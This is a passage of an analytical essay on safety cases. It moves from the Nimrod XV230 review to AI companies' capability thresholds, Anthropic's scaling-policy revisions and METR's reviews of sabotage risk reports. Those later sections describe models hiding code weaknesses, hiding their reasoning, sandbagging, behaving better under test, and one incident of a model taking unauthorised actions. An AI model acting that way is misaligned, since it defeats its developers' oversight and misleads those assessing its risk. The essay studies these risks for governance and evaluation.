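Several facts fit post-decisional accountability, because the people involved already had a position to defend. The RAF had been flying Nimrods for decades, and a finding that they were unsafe might have grounded the fleet while it was needed for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. BAE Systems was assessing designs it had inherited from its predecessors. The project team had accepted BAE's work as complete before classifying H73, so calling the hazard intolerable would have raised awkward questions about that decision.

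But defensive bolstering takes effort, and BAE's assessors left the hot-air pipe's hazard unclassified. If they had been trying to defend the design, they would more likely have argued that the pipe was harmless.

Haste and cost explain this better. The summary of the review describes rushed work and corners cut at BAE Systems, and a project team that put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years and, according to Human Factors 101, had more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives. The people involved were accountable mainly for money. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) quotes a former senior RAF officer who said that officers had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but "by 2004, you had to be on top of your budget" to get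 ahead.

The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" need not have come from self-defence either, since someone with no stake in the aircraft could have drawn the same mistaken conclusion from its long record.

BAE's conduct at the handover comes closest to distortion, because its managers knew that much of the work was unfinished and let their customer think otherwise. But this doesn't show that they hid a known danger, because nobody had properly assessed H73 and they may not have had any opinion about how risky it was.

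In one respect, the Nimrod's assessors faced too little accountability. BAE Systems was supposed to answer to two well-informed audiences of the kind Lerner and Tetlock favoured, but neither asked an intelligent question at the handover meetings. An author who expects nobody to read a report has little reason to look for its weaknesses, or even to defend them well.

Haddon-Cave judged the safety case knowing that 14 people had died, which may have made his verdict harsher. Poor safety cases rarely face a public inquiry unless there has been an accident. Still, unread reports and unclassified hazards would have been serious faults even if XV230 had never crashed.

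Other safety cases had faults like the Nimrod's. In a 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave recalled that Lord Cullen heard similar complaints about railway safety cases after the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. A former railway inspector told Cullen's inquiry that auditors chased "paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Haddon-Cave found that consultants had padded some military safety cases to justify their invoices, and that others were tailored to give the answer the customer wanted. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation now includes an appendix on the Nimrod's lessons in its guide for inspectors.

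### Trying to show that a system is unsafe

In a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in certification, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret ambiguous evidence as a sign of safety. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Such people can nearly always find some supporting evidence. If a Nimrod leaks fuel several times without catching fire, an engineer who has to show that the aircraft is safe may take this as proof that leaks are harmless, while another engineer may see a series of near misses.

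Reviewers can develop the same bias. In a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's worry that regulators adopt the mindset of the people who present the evidence, when they should act as opponents.

Leveson's remedy is to reverse the task and have safety engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. For the Nimrod, they would imagine a fire in the bay and work out what could cause it, asking whether fuel could get in, whether anything there was hot enough to ignite it, and whether the fuel could reach it. The answer to all three questions was yes, and an engineer could have discovered this without first suspecting that the aircraft was dangerous.

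The Nimrod is an awkward example for this argument because BAE's assessors did identify the possibility of a fire from the hot-air pipe, as Hazard H73. However, they failed to assess it, and the project team then dismissed it. Searching for dangers does little good if nobody has the time or authority to act on the findings.

Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message in the same discussion, claims that engineers who must follow a specific process aren't subject to confirmation bias, because they don't choose which information to give the regulator. This seems too strong, because the project team's process required it to classify each hazard, but people still had to judge how likely each one was. Ladkin (2014), replying to Rae, asks why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs in the United States don't suffer from the bias "in spades". Many of them work for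 the manufacturers whose designs they approve.

Leveson relies on accident reports and general research on confirmation bias. A more direct test would be to give two teams the same flawed design, ask one to show it is safe and the other to show it is unsafe, and count the flaws each team finds.

### Checks that always reassure

A safety check can mislead people even if nobody is biased. In a 2017 paper, Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander used the term "probative blindness" for safety work that raises people's confidence without being able to reveal a problem. QinetiQ's approval is an example. Its staff had not read BAE's reports and would have signed whatever the reports contained, so the ministry could learn nothing about the aircraft from their signature.

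An invented example shows how much false confidence this can create. Suppose that 10% of new designs are dangerous, and that a review approves 99% of the safe ones and 95% of the dangerous ones. After a design passes, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen only from 10% to 9.6%. But managers who believe the review catches nine out of ten dangerous designs will put the chance at about 1.1%. They would be better off without the review, because then they would know that the risk was 10%.

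Rae and Alexander drew their examples from past accidents, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is. A blind check on a safe system does no visible harm. Managers can look for the problem before an accident by asking what result would have made the reviewers withhold approval. If nobody can think of one, the review is probably blind.

### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers have tried to make safety cases more rigorous by calculating how confident readers should be in the conclusion. An assessor gives each piece of evidence a number, and a formula combines them. People could easily come to value the result because it is easy to defend, even if it is not accurate.

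In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve methods for calculating how confident to be in a safety argument. The inventors had seldom tested their methods in experiments or against historical cases. They had usually published one example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway changed details of those examples and found that the methods could also give implausible answers.

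Averaging shows how easily this can happen, as in the following invented case. Suppose a safety case claims that its authors have all 50 of an aircraft's hazards under control. They are 99% confident about 49 of them, but only 10% confident about the last, a fuel fire that nobody has assessed properly. The average confidence is:

(49 × 0.99 + 0.10) / 50 = 0.972

The claim is false if even one hazard is out of control, so it cannot be more likely than its weakest part. Its probability is therefore at most 10%, or about 6% if the doubts about the different hazards are independent. But a director who sees the average of 97.2% will probably be reassured, and adding more small, well-controlled hazards would raise that average without making the aircraft safer.

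Multiplying the probabilities avoids this mistake but wrongly assumes that the doubts are independent. A single outdated set of drawings could undermine the evidence for dozens of hazards at once. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods need further testing before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service, but they did not show that a trustworthy method is impossible.

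### Bad practice or a bad method?

Safety-case practitioners accept many of these criticisms but blame how organisations write and review safety cases. Haddon-Cave largely agreed, and in 2017 called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. His review recommended keeping them, but making them shorter, writing them in-house and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role. It also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry rejected risk cases.

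Tim Kelly of the University of York had described many of the same faults in 2008, a year before the review. One was the "apologetic safety case", whose authors explain away a flaw because a redesign would cost too much or cause political trouble. This is closer to defensive bolstering than anything BAE's assessors did. Kelly also noticed that teams often had someone to build the argument but nobody with the skill to challenge it. He and a York colleague, John McDermid, advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and to point out where the controls still fall short.

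Feakins and colleagues, also at York, say that engineers should start a safety case at the beginning of development, so that it can change the design. An aircraft engine is safe to use because its designers made careful decisions from the start, not only because it passed its tests. They criticise researchers on AI safety cases for concentrating on arguments made after a company has built its model. The Nimrod's assessors started much later still, about 30 years after the aircraft entered service.

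This reply becomes impossible to refute if practitioners treat every bad safety case as a misuse of the method. The same faults appeared on the railways and in military aviation, which suggests that organisations find bad safety cases easier to produce than good ones. A company choosing a method needs to know how it works when busy people use it to meet a deadline, as well as how experts would use it.

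Practitioners have a stronger argument when they point to the alternatives. Regulators certify civil aircraft largely by checking that manufacturers have followed detailed rules and standards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check that a system matched its specification. This record is impressive given that the checks are mostly code reviews and ordinary testing. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the failures that did occur to requirements that didn't cover every hazard.

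The Boeing 737 MAX is the main example. Its flight-control software, MCAS, could repeatedly push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, which led to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Even a perfect check that software meets its specification won't make it safe if the specification is dangerous. Rules work best against dangers that rule-makers already understand, which is a serious limitation for a new technology.

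Both sides have a professional stake in the dispute. Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, while Leveson developed a rival method of hazard analysis. But they disagree less than it may seem. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's, and Bloomfield and Rushby now promote a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, partly to counter biased judgement.

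### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also defend safety cases, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously and acknowledge a larger gap in the evidence. Engineers should know whether a safety activity works and is worth the cost, but for most such activities nobody has found out. Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a better safety case would have saved XV230 is a well-informed judgement about one aircraft, but it doesn't show how many accidents safety cases have prevented elsewhere.

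Comparing accidents before and after an industry adopts safety cases doesn't work well as a test of their effect, because serious accidents are too rare. Suppose an industry averages two disasters per decade, and safety cases cut this to one. A decade with one disaster or none would look like a success, but it would happen about 41% of the time even if safety cases had no effect. Researchers would need many decades of data, and by then the technology would have changed as well.

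The effect of safety cases is also hard to isolate in offshore oil. After Piper Alpha, the government introduced safety cases, but it also gave responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator, and companies modified their platforms. If accidents then became less common, any of these changes could be the reason. Results might not carry over to other countries either. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports a published criticism that the value of safety cases depends on the regulatory culture around them.

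Researchers could learn more quickly by counting the dangers that a safety case leads engineers to fix than by counting disasters, which are much rarer. They would have to count repairs rather than listed hazards, because the Nimrod's safety case listed hazard H73 but nobody made the pipe any safer.

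## Have capability thresholds distorted companies' own risk assessments?

If the Nimrod's project team had called Hazard H73 intolerable, the RAF might have had to ground the fleet. An AI company can face similar disruption if it decides that a model has crossed a capability threshold. For more than two years, Anthropic's policy implied that it would pause if a model crossed certain thresholds before the right protections were ready. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026, and the man who led the change says the commitment put pressure on its risk assessments.

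### How the pause commitment worked

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections.

Under the procedure, staff tested a model and the company decided whether it had crossed a threshold. If it had, the company decided whether its protections met the standard for that threshold. If they fell short, the company had to restrict both the model's release and further training. Anthropic called each set of protections an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The filters and defences against theft described earlier belong to ASL-3. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

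Suppose a new model would earn $200 million a month, and the protections required at the next capability level would take six months to build. Deciding that the model has crossed the threshold would delay $1.2 billion in revenue. The company avoids that delay if its own staff and executives judge that the model falls short of the threshold or that existing protections are good enough.

The commitment was never absolute. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a broader exception that let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

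### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. On the day Anthropic dropped the commitment, he gave his own reasons for the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He had wanted the change for about a year.

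Karnofsky was worried about two thresholds that no model had yet crossed. CBRN-4 covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI R&D-5 covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching these capabilities within two years. Staff generally understood that the company would then have to protect its models from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without a pause, possibly of years, or something close to one.

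He writes that the company's risk assessment therefore felt "subject to distortive pressures". Declaring that a model had crossed either line could have badly damaged the company, and he saw little benefit to the public. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that protections were on track. He does not think Anthropic made "unreasonable calls".

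Karnofsky therefore reports pressure towards distortion but not distortion itself. His denial does not rule out a subtler problem, because several answers can be reasonable when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose one competent assessor puts the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 20% and another puts it at 45%. If the true chance tends to lie halfway between them, a company that always adopts the lower figure will underestimate it by 12.5 percentage points on average, even though each judgement would look reasonable on its own.

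His account is valuable because he was present and because the admission is awkward for his employer. But it also helps his case, since pressure on assessors was one of his main arguments for dropping the commitment. He gives no example of an estimate or a draft that changed. Like the students who predicted Robert's grades, assessors who persuaded themselves of a convenient belief might not have noticed doing so.

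The pressure Karnofsky describes also applied to judgements about protections. He recalls that Anthropic staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even technically sophisticated employees from stealing a model they had permission to use. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company would probably have met without one of its most prominent new security measures. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic settled part of this question by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. Eight days later, it announced it was activating ASL-3.

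Although this looks suspicious, Anthropic gave a substantive reason for it. The weapons threat it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to get one by defeating the filters than through employee theft. An outsider would need the dated drafts to find out whether the reasoning or the deadline came first.

### When having to explain helped

Karnofsky also gives an example of accountability working well. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wrote a report for its board and the public on why its protections met the standard. He worked on the report and found that collecting everything in one place showed the company where its protections were weakest and which parts of its argument mattered most.

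The report continued to influence people after publication. When colleagues discussed exempting a customer from the filters or changing how the filters worked, someone often pointed out that "we'll have to explain why in our next update". Karnofsky thinks this discouraged changes that would increase risk, without ruling them out when there was a good reason.

This was pre-decisional accountability, because staff knew before deciding on each proposed change that they would have to explain it. Explaining a change also took less effort than a pause would have. A team with a good reason to weaken a filter could do so and write a paragraph about it, so it had little reason to misdescribe the risk. However, the requirement could do harm if it made staff reluctant to make a useful change that was hard to explain.

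Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Defending models against attempts to get around their filters was such a goal, and he thinks Anthropic would not have defended them as well without something like the policy. He expects people who consider a requirement unreasonable to follow its wording but neglect its purpose.

### What version 3 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its existing protections but moved the most demanding future ones into the recommendations for the industry. It also introduced the risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which it grades itself.

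Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not show that the risk was either low or high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, a single company might be unable to build the strictest protections alone. Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Karnofsky adds that it is easier to be honest in a risk report when a frank conclusion has no excessive consequences for the company.

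Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), now in force, still includes some conditional promises to delay development. The company will delay if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. That delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, provided it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument.

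These promises may shift the pressure from companies' judgements about their models to their judgements about their lead over rivals. Executives who want to continue no longer have to believe that their model falls short of a threshold. They only have to doubt that they have a clear lead, which will usually be easy to justify because rivals keep their plans secret.

### A threshold that kept changing

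Anthropic has also repeatedly redefined its threshold for automated AI research:

| Version | Date | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two separate thresholds: fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
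| 3.1 | April 2026 | As before, but progress means AI's overall abilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Progress has doubled or is expected to, AI plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further |

The current version also keeps the other test described earlier, whether models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers.

The April change came soon after a March survey in which Anthropic asked 130 employees how much AI increased their output. The median answer was about fourfold (Quartz, 2026). If the threshold had referred to researchers' productivity, that answer would have suggested that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic said it was clarifying its language because readers had found it unclear. The distinction is also sensible, since researchers who write code four times as fast may still have to wait for the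 same computers to finish their experiments.

In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed constant or slowed because other sources of progress were declining. It meant the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, but admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Both clarifications excluded something that might have counted as crossing the threshold. One would expect this from executives who were trying to avoid the threshold, but also from honest ones, because nobody needs to settle the details of a threshold until models get close to it.

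*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors it had met the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company would keep moving the threshold to avoid ever crossing it. Anthropic based the statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

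Karnofsky's theory predicts that a company will more readily admit to crossing a threshold once the admission no longer implies a pause. Anthropic made such an admission less than nine months after removing the pause requirement. But its models had also improved a great deal, and it was about to sell shares under laws that punish companies for misleading investors. Any of these could explain the announcement. Outsiders cannot easily check the announcement because Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts secret.

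### Was removing the commitment the right remedy?

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first because they thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously. They doubt that a risk report would do the same if the company found the risk unacceptable but still defended releasing the model.

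They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have admitted that it was unlikely to pause, which they considered the best of the three. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. But they point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

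Critics have a strong reply to Karnofsky. If a promise tempts a company to misreport, cancelling the promise gives the company what it would have gained by misreporting. When an accountant is under pressure to hide losses, the usual remedy is an outside auditor, not permission to ignore the losses. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and let independent experts decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Experts with no shares in the company and no stake in the launch would have had much less reason to favour the answer that suited the company.

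Independent judgement would have reduced the pressure on assessors, but it would not have answered Karnofsky's other objection. He thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would probably have done more harm than good, because competitors would have treated it as an opportunity. If he is right, independent experts could have triggered a harmful pause by correctly finding that a model had crossed the line. Otherwise, the critics' remedy was better, because it would have fixed the assessment and kept the protection. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the value of pausing alone, which evidence about honest reporting cannot settle.

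Anthropic said in its policy that no well-established organisations existed to review its risk reports. Williams and Freund reply that the company could have done more to help create them. Anthropic has since said, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators have begun this work. Anthropic's executives still decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

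The change weakened accountability in another way. Some people had understood the old policy as a firm promise and supported the company partly for that reason. If a company can replace a public standard when meeting it becomes too expensive, the public has less power to hold it to the next one. Karnofsky, however, argues that treating every revision as a betrayal will make companies afraid to admit that a policy isn't working.

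### Companies that assumed the worst

Several companies have applied expensive protections when the evidence was unclear, which would be rare if assessors always skewed their findings towards "not crossed".

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the weapons threshold. But its models were passing most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Meanwhile, it had to maintain its filters and deal with complaints from customers whose harmless requests they had blocked.

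OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology, the level at which its safety framework requires extra protections, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it did the same for the hacking abilities of its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Google DeepMind also added protections as a precaution in August 2025, after its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached an early-warning level for helping people make weapons of mass destruction.

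These cases are good evidence against the simplest version of the worry. However, the companies had the protections ready, so they could use them and still launch their models on time. Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost. The pressure Karnofsky describes came from thresholds that required protections the company did not know how to build. A better test of honesty would be an ambiguous result at one of those thresholds, where caution would stop a launch.

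A company can also classify a model's abilities cautiously and then dispute which safeguards that classification requires. After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused it of omitting safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for models with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods, and that it had no evidence that this model could. It denied breaking its framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

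The way a company defines its threshold can make an unwelcome finding easier to avoid. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model whose risk was "critical", meaning that the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. An assessor could therefore avoid having to stop development by showing that a competitor's model offered the same help. This may be reasonable, since stopping would prevent little harm in that case, but it also gives assessors an incentive to look hard for a comparable model. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, much like Anthropic's old escape clause.

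Nobody in a position like Karnofsky's at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta seems to have published a similar account. The lack of such accounts is not evidence that assessors at those companies feel less pressure. Anthropic publishes more about its reasoning than most companies, so it is easier to criticise.

### Asking the staff

The clearest example of a doubtful threshold judgement is Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that those tests could no longer rule this out. According to the system card, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

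Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But five had at first given answers suggesting that it already could or probably would. Some of the five had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks. The company contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

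Following up on odd answers is good practice, and some of the five probably had misunderstood the question. The trouble is that the company seems to have followed up only on answers pointing towards the threshold. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that, after careful thought, six of 16 employees would say that a model has crossed a threshold and ten would say it has not. Two people in each group misread the question and give the wrong answer:

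| | Say "crossed" | Say "not crossed" |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 6 | 10 |
| After questioning only those who said "crossed" | 4 | 12 |
| After questioning everyone | 6 | 10 |

The final count in this example is too low because the two people who wrongly said "not crossed" never get a chance to correct their answers. This happens even though every correction is right and nobody is dishonest.

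Staff may also conform to what they think the company wants. They know which answer would be easier for their employer, and many own shares in it. A colleague who asks "Did you really mean that?" may hint at the answer the company expects. Experiments on accountability would suggest asking staff to write down their reasons before the follow-up, and having someone outside the company conduct it.

Whether the model crossed the entry-level threshold made little practical difference, though. Crossing it would have required a report on the risk of sabotage, and Anthropic had already promised a similar report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to avoid relying solely on subjective assessments. Two weeks after publishing the report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the threshold.

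The company repeated the survey for Claude Mythos Preview in April. One of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the participants, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't do so. By then, the answers could no longer trigger anything under the policy. Two surveys are far too few to show that the company questioned inconvenient answers only when they mattered.

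### Accountability or money?

The pressure Karnofsky describes is mostly commercial. A pause would have reduced Anthropic's revenue and weakened its position in the race, even if nobody had asked the company to explain itself. Accountability pressure can exist even when no money is at stake. The two are easy to confuse because a launch brings in revenue and also leads investors, regulators and critics to ask for explanations.

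Commercial pressures don't always work against caution. Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after incidents reported in July, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). When it announced a further slowdown on 30 November, it also moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. But its shares rose on the news of the slowdown, which came amid growing criticism from people who work on AI safety (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The announcement may have pleased both critics and investors, so it isn't clear that slowing down cost Anthropic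 more than continuing would have.

An experiment could separate the two pressures. A company could give assessors the test results for an old model, with its name removed, and ask for the chance that it crossed a threshold. It would randomly tell some of them that a positive finding would delay a launch, and some that they would have to justify their answer to the chief executive. If each pressure lowered estimates by ten percentage points, the average answers might look like this:

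| What assessors believe | If only commercial pressure matters | If only accountability pressure matters |
|---|---|---|
| No delay, no need to justify | 30% | 30% |
| Delay, no need to justify | 20% | 30% |
| No delay, need to justify | 30% | 20% |
| Delay, need to justify | 20% | 20% |

Accountability could also raise the estimates, for example if assessors expected a critic to blame them for missing a danger. The experiment would probably underestimate both effects, because assessors would feel less pressure over an old model than over one their company was about to sell.

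For real decisions, a company would need to keep each assessor's dated private estimate from before they discussed the results or saw a draft. It would also need to record the planned launch date, what it stood to lose from a positive finding, who the assessors expected to read their reasoning, and why each estimate later changed. Surveys would need to include everyone's original and follow-up answers. With a reporting model like the one described earlier, an outsider could then compare what people believed with what they reported, and see whether the gap grew with the potential loss or varied with the expected readers.

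The February 2026 change offered a rare chance to do this. It sharply reduced what Anthropic would lose by finding that a model had crossed its highest thresholds, while the company's board, staff and critics stayed mostly the same. If assessors had privately estimated the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 shortly before and after the change, with no new test results in between, a sudden rise would have suggested that the threat of a pause had been lowering their estimates. However, the new policy also introduced risk reports and more outside review, which could also have affected the estimates.

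## What have outside reviewers found in AI companies' safety arguments?

No AI company has published the dated private estimates that would show whether its assessors believed what it reported. Outside reviews are the nearest substitute. Reviewers can't see what the assessors believed, but they can judge whether the company's evidence supports the level of risk it states. If a company calls a risk "very low" when its evidence would fit a moderate risk equally well, it has claimed too much, even if its assessors believed the claim.

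METR has done most of this work. These are its verdicts on five arguments by Anthropic:

| Subject of the argument | Anthropic's rating of the risk | Did METR agree? | Did METR think the argument supported the rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Very low but not negligible | Yes | Yes, with reservations |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Very low but not negligible | Yes | Only in part |
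| Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Very low | Yes | No |
| Misalignment (August 2026) | Low | Yes, as a best guess | Not with confidence |
| Automated research (August 2026) | Low | Yes | It doubted the claim about the threshold |

METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating all five times, and each time it doubted some of the reasoning.

### A practice run

Anthropic wrote the first of these reports as practice for requirements that its policy might later impose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that a model would act on its own, against its developers' wishes, in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a weakness in the company's code for a future misaligned model to exploit. Karnofsky was one of the report's four authors.

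They considered nine such routes to catastrophe and made three general claims about Claude Opus 4: that it was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes generous access to Anthropic's material, including unredacted drafts, sample data from alignment tests, a critical review by Anthropic staff and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher threshold for autonomy. METR interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions behind the report's argument, but could not publish the answers.

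METR agreed that the risk was very low on all nine routes, but only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Anthropic's staff had relied partly on finding no bad intentions in the reasoning that Opus 4 writes out as it works. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory act on a bad aim almost instinctively, without writing it down. It considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because of Opus 4's limited abilities.

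Some of the smaller criticisms concerned evidence that was irrelevant to the claim it was meant to support. Users could easily trick Opus 4 into ignoring its instructions, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model could not carry out complicated plans. METR replied that being easy to trick is almost no evidence of how capable a model is. Anthropic also argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, because staff would then use it less. METR replied that a model might do this to mislead researchers about the trend while it waited for a better opportunity.

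METR also asked Anthropic which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. A similar question can expose a probatively blind check.

An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant. METR says that Anthropic fixed many of the problems in the published report and answered others in conversation or in writing. At least part of the drop is therefore due to a better report, and readers can check those fixes. The rest could be due to good answers, or to reviewers becoming more sympathetic after talking to the people they were reviewing. Readers can't check the answers because they were private.

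The pilot was an easy test of the process because Anthropic had already released both models, it wrote the report for practice, and almost everyone involved thought the risk was very low. Reviewers and authors can easily cooperate when neither expects the answer to hurt the company.

### Agreeing for other reasons

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating for sabotage in February 2026. Anthropic did not believe that the model had "dangerous coherent goals" or that it could deceive people well enough to invalidate the evidence. METR (2026) read a version of Anthropic's report that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version.

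METR again agreed with the rating, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted the tests Anthropic used to look for misalignment. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so good results may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that these tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

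METR was more confident because customers had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. This is real evidence, but it is limited in the same way as the Nimrod's long record. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a 20% chance that a dangerous model would cause a noticeable incident in its first few weeks. A quiet start would lower the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 8%. This evidence also comes too late to help with the decision to release.

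The gap between conclusion and argument was widest in Anthropic's February assessment of automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for which Anthropic again shared extra non-public material, says the company's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

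METR also found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no". The mistake hardly matters statistically. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 employees at random and all of them had said no, as many as 17% of their colleagues might still have said yes, using a 95% confidence limit. With 15 answers, the figure is 18%. But the mistake made the result look slightly more reassuring, and nobody at the company caught it before publication.

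METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field. Anthropic therefore reached its conclusion, which METR considered right, before much of the evidence that persuaded METR was available.

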